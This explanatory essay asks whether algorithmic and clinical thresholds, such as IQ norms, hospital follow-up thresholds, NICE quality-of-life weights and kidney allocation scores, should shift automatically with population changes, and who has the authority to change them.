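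Kanaya and Ceci (2018), in *Longitudinal IQ Trends in Children Diagnosed with Emotional Disturbance*, summarise the effect in American schools. Low-scoring children lost about 5 points when they moved from the WISC-R, a widely used test, to its successor, the WISC-III. Many had earlier scored between 70 and 75, so the drop was often enough to change their diagnosis to intellectual disability. Children who took the WISC-R twice gained less than a point, and diagnoses among them did not increase significantly. Science News' *IQ Yo-Yo*, which covers an earlier study by Kanaya's team, reports that diagnoses fall towards the end of a test's use and rise sharply again when a new one replaces it.

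The damage depends on how heavily a decision relies on the score. Kanaya and Ceci's study followed 109 children diagnosed with emotional disturbance. Scores fell by an average of 7.6 points among the 25 who switched from the WISC-R to the WISC-III, but the new norms did not significantly change who kept the diagnosis. The sample is small, so a modest effect could have gone undetected.

Intelligence norms should follow the population and obesity limits should not, because the two serve different purposes. Excess weight harms a child's health just as much if the neighbours are heavy too. Special education partly serves children who cannot keep up with lessons designed for their classmates, so a comparison with those classmates is relevant. If the support were instead for people who cannot handle money or travel alone, a rise in the average score would be a poor reason to change who gets it.

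Continuous correction may avoid the sudden jumps, but only if the trend continues at the assumed rate. The American association of specialists in intellectual disability recommends subtracting 0.3 points for every year since a test's norms were collected. Winter, Trudel and Kaufman (2024), in *Wait, Where's the Flynn Effect on the WAIS-5?*, compared the newest adult test with older ones and found a difference of only 1.2 points a decade, rather than 3. For someone who scored 74 on a test whose norms were 16 years old, the recommended correction gives 69, but the newer rate gives 72.

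The comparison covered only 284 people, and the researchers warn against applying it to children. They also cite a study of more than 10,000 adolescents in which reasoning scores rose among those above 130 but fell by 4.9 points among those below 70. If that is typical, a correction based on the average moves scores in the wrong direction for the people whose diagnosis depends on it.

American courts use these scores to decide whether a prisoner is exempt from execution. In May 2026 the Supreme Court dismissed, without ruling on the merits, a case about how to consider intelligence tests in such decisions, according to the Washington Examiner's *Supreme Court decision on death row IQ case will spare prisoner's life* (2026).

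### A threshold that follows the neighbours

Weightings raise a different problem because people can agree on the facts and still weigh errors differently. Suppose one group of patients thinks a missed case is 9 times as bad as a false alarm. To minimize expected harm by that weighting, a hospital serving only them should offer follow-up tests at a risk of 1 / (1 + 9) = 10%. For a group that thinks a missed case is 4 times as bad, the threshold would be 1 / (1 + 4) = 20%.

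The hospital wants one threshold for everyone, so it averages the two ratios, weighted by each group's share of patients. When the first group makes up 80% of patients, the average is 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 4 = 8, and the threshold is 1/9, or 11.1%. When the mix reaches 50/50, the average is 6.5 and the threshold is 13.3%. A patient with a 12% risk gets a follow-up before the change but not after it, even though her illness, risk and values are the same and nobody's values in either group have changed.

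The result also depends on how the hospital averages:

| What the hospital averages | Threshold at 80/20 | Threshold at 50/50 |
|---|---|---|
| How many times as bad a missed case is (9 and 4) | 11.1% | 13.3% |
| What fraction of a missed case a false alarm is (1/9 and 1/4) | 12.2% | 15.3% |
| The two groups' thresholds (10% and 20%) | 12.0% | 15.0% |

The first two rows contain the same opinions, expressed the other way round. In the second row, the patient would never have had a follow-up, even at 80/20. The hospital cannot determine from any data which row is correct, so an "automatic" weighting still depends on a choice somebody made when writing the software.

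Nobody voted on the change to the hospital's threshold, so it was not democratic responsiveness. When newcomers to a city vote for lower taxes, residents who liked the old rate have no special complaint, because the vote followed a debate and the losing side can try again. The hospital's software instead inferred opinions from group membership. It also counted only the people who happened to be patients, who may differ from the citizens who pay for the hospital and from those who cannot reach it.

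Whether a setting should follow the population depends mostly on who bears the burden of its errors. If a false alarm gives a patient a week of worry and a painful test, her neighbours' views about worry and pain are no reason to refuse her a follow-up. If it uses an appointment that someone else needs, her neighbours do have a claim. But that claim supports a public decision about how to share appointments, rather than a threshold that moves whenever the patient list changes.

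### Asking each person

The hospital could ask patients how they weigh the two errors and give each their own threshold. At a 12% risk, members of the first group would get a follow-up and members of the second would not. Among 1,000 patients with that risk, the hospital would provide 800 follow-ups if the groups were split 80/20 and 500 if they were split 50/50. The total would still change with the population, but no patient's care would depend on other patients' preferences. Individual thresholds would also spare the second group follow-ups that its members don't consider worth having. With the 80/20 split, the shared threshold of 11.1% gave follow-ups to all 200 of them.

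Individual choice fits medicine well. *Ethics and governance of trustworthy medical artificial intelligence* criticizes most treatment algorithms for aiming for the longest life when some patients would rather have less pain. But as with a voice assistant's settings, the system needs a default for patients who haven't stated a preference. If the hospital bases that default on the demographic mix of its patients, the original problem returns for those who haven't chosen.

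Other decisions cannot be left to personal choice. A patient with sepsis may be too ill to state a preference. A welfare applicant would never choose to be investigated, so somebody else has to weigh the burden on the applicant against the public money at stake. Where appointments are scarce, a patient could claim to fear a missed diagnosis in order to be seen sooner.

### Arguments for adapting

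Accuracy is the least controversial reason to adapt, because a model fitted to an earlier population may serve newcomers worse, and they had no part in choosing the old data. The best reply is that accuracy justifies updating only a system's estimates, not its standards. For example, a clinic can measure newcomers' weight accurately without changing what counts as a healthy weight.

Weightings seem to need updating too, because a public service spends the public's money and should presumably reflect what the public cares about now. But a population's group mix is a poor measure of its opinions, since members of a group disagree with one another and their views can change while the mix stays the same. This is an argument for asking people again at regular intervals and letting someone answerable to them decide what to do with the results.

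The strongest argument for letting a setting follow the population is that a fixed setting also favours someone, as a recent British case shows. NICE assesses whether medicines are worth their cost to the health service in England, and its *EQ-5D-5L value set modular update* (2026) explains how it values a patient's quality of life. Patients answer a questionnaire about mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain and anxiety. Weights based on surveys of the public turn the answers into a score, where 0 represents being dead and 1 perfect health, and NICE multiplies the score by length of life. The weights still in use in early 2026 dated from the early 1990s, and NICE gave the country's changed demographics as one reason to replace them.

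In a sample of 39 past decisions, the new weights would have had these median effects:

| Type of medicine | Change in cost per year of healthy life gained |
|---|---|
| Cancer medicines | 12% lower |
| Other medicines that lengthen life | 9% lower, with mixed results |
| Other medicines that improve life without lengthening it | 59% higher |

The old weights therefore favoured people with conditions such as migraine and ulcerative colitis, and the new ones favour people with cancer, so neither set is neutral. The figures do not measure the effect of demographic change, because attitudes, health care and survey methods also changed, and the new questionnaire offers five answer levels instead of three. The 59% comes from only 11 estimates, and NICE expects price cuts to prevent most losses of access.

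Supporters of fixed settings can reply that at least somebody approved the old weights, and that companies and patients had planned around them. That is a reason to announce changes in advance and phase them in, but it doesn't justify using the same survey for thirty years.

### Arguments against adapting

A setting that follows the population can make an injustice look normal, as an obesity chart updated every year would have done with children's weight. Settings that follow a group's values can have the same problem. Suppose a group says that false alarms are very bad because hospitals have treated its members roughly. If a hospital set its threshold to match this view, it would offer them fewer tests and miss more of their cancers. But it can't simply overrule them, since they know better than anyone what a needless test there is like. It would do better to improve how it treats them,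 then ask again how bad they think false alarms are.

Averaging people's preferences gives a majority more influence than its share of the population. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (Feffer, Heidari and Lipton, 2023) analyses a proposal for self-driving cars that would average people's moral preferences. It models two groups that give different weights to the features of each option. By the paper's formula, a minority of 20% that disagrees with the majority about half of all choices gets its way in only 15.6% of the disputes. Its share falls as disagreement grows, reaching 11.6% when the groups disagree about two-thirds of choices. The best reply to freezing the weights to protect minorities is that this protects whichever group was in the majority when the weights were set, even after it has become a minority itself.

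People can also manipulate an average by exaggerating their answers. In the hospital example at 80/20, the first group can bring the average back to its preferred 9 by claiming that a missed case is 10.25 times as bad. If the first group answers honestly but the second claims that missed cases don't matter at all, the threshold rises to 12.2% and the patient with a 12% risk loses her follow-up. Feffer and colleagues prove that when both groups in their model answer strategically, the process may never settle, and that if it does, the majority wins every dispute.

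Some methods discourage exaggeration. Using the median answer removes the reward for it but lets the majority decide the result, so the threshold would be 10% while the first group was larger and jump to 20% once the second overtook it. Using one randomly chosen person's weights for each decision would give a minority of 20% its way in 20% of disputes, but patients with identical needs would get different care by chance. A survey of randomly chosen people who do not know how their answers will affect them is probably harder to manipulate than an open online form, but larger groups would still have more influence over the result.

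Instability is a problem even if everyone is honest. With the median, a hospital whose mix stays close to 50/50 could switch between 10% and 20% from month to month. Reviews at fixed intervals prevent that, but long intervals lead to sudden jumps, like those that occur when intelligence tests are renormed. NICE chose to apply its new weights only to evaluations that start after the change, and not to reopen old recommendations solely because of it. This gives companies and patients some certainty, but it also means judging two similar medicines differently for a while.

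The most serious objection to automatic updates is that they change policy without authority. If a health board announced that it would raise the threshold for follow-up tests from 11.1% to 13.3%, patients could protest and a court might ask for reasons. If the software makes the same change because the patient list has changed, patients have no announcement to protest against.

However, an authority can approve a rule in advance, as legislatures do when they link pensions to prices. After seeing which patients would gain and lose, a board could decide that the threshold will follow a survey of patients every three years, staying between 10% and 14%. The change would then be both automatic and authorised. So the rule that only estimates may follow the population automatically is slightly too strict. Weightings may also do so if someone with authority over them has approved the updating rule,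 its limits and a review date.

### Who may change a weighting

Statisticians have no special claim to set a weighting, but they often set one by choosing a software default. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* describes building a system as an opportunity, because it forces people to state values that doctors might otherwise leave unspoken. *From static snapshots to longitudinal trajectories*, a review of AI in women's reproductive health, says such a statement should specify what happens above and below the threshold, how many false alarms and missed cases are acceptable, and whether the action can be reversed.

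American kidney allocation shows how hard it is to collect weights fairly. The national transplant network decided to rank patients by a single score that combines urgency, waiting time and other factors. In its ethics paper, the network says that such a score makes the weight of each factor more transparent (OPTN, 2021). To help set the weights, it asked people to compare pairs of patients. Larkin (2022), in *Continuous Distribution of Kidneys Winter 2022 Prioritization Exercise*, reports that 431 people took part. Transplant hospital professionals made up 65% of them, patients 10%, and the general public and others 1%.

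A plain average therefore leaned towards the professionals, and the report also gives a version in which six groups count equally. That version gives each of the four or so people in the last group about 65 times the influence of a hospital professional. Neither version represents people with kidney disease. Larkin warns the committee that the exercise is not an opinion survey, tells it to read the participants' comments alongside the ratings, and leaves it to choose the weights. Cambridge University Press' *Negotiating values* (2025) reports that the numbers influenced the policy for lungs, but for other organs mattered more as a way to draw comments from a broader public. That seems a sensible use of a small and lopsided sample.

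Britain divides authority over its medicine weights between members of the public, who supply the preferences, and independent experts, who check the data. NICE declined to use an earlier set of weights for England, published in 2018, after reviewers raised concerns about its quality. NICE then consulted on the new set and published an assessment of which groups might lose, including people with multiple sclerosis and Duchenne muscular dystrophy. *NICE has updated how it values quality of life* (Lamb, 2026), written for the drug industry's trade body, reports that NICE confirmed the change on 27 August 2026. The trade body fears that some patients will lose access to medicines.

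How much the health service should pay for a year of healthy life is a separate weighting. The UK government's *Changes to NICE regulations* (2026) describes regulations that gave ministers a limited power to set it. Splitting the decisions makes each body answerable for its own part, but their decisions can conflict. *Seven reflections on the UK EQ-5D-5L value set*, from the health economics research group OHE, points out that the new weights could favour end-of-life cancer treatments, which NICE's rules on severe illness had given relatively less priority. Someone has to check the combined effect, as an operator does when a model is retrained but its old threshold is kept.

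A body that sets weights also has to decide whom to consult, and a list of demographic groups is a poor guide. Mahamadou, Gichoya and Trotsyuk (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness Beyond Legally Protected Groups and When Group Labels Are Unknown*, reviewed 73 studies of fairness in healthcare AI and found that 90% defined groups by demographic characteristics such as sex, race or age. They then asked patients, clinicians and developers who might be harmed by three AI tools at Stanford's hospitals. From the answers, they identified eleven groups, most of them defined by medical condition or social and economic circumstances. Weights based on age and ethnicity would not reflect changes in the size of most of those groups, so the body has to find out who would be harmed by each error before it chooses whose views to collect.
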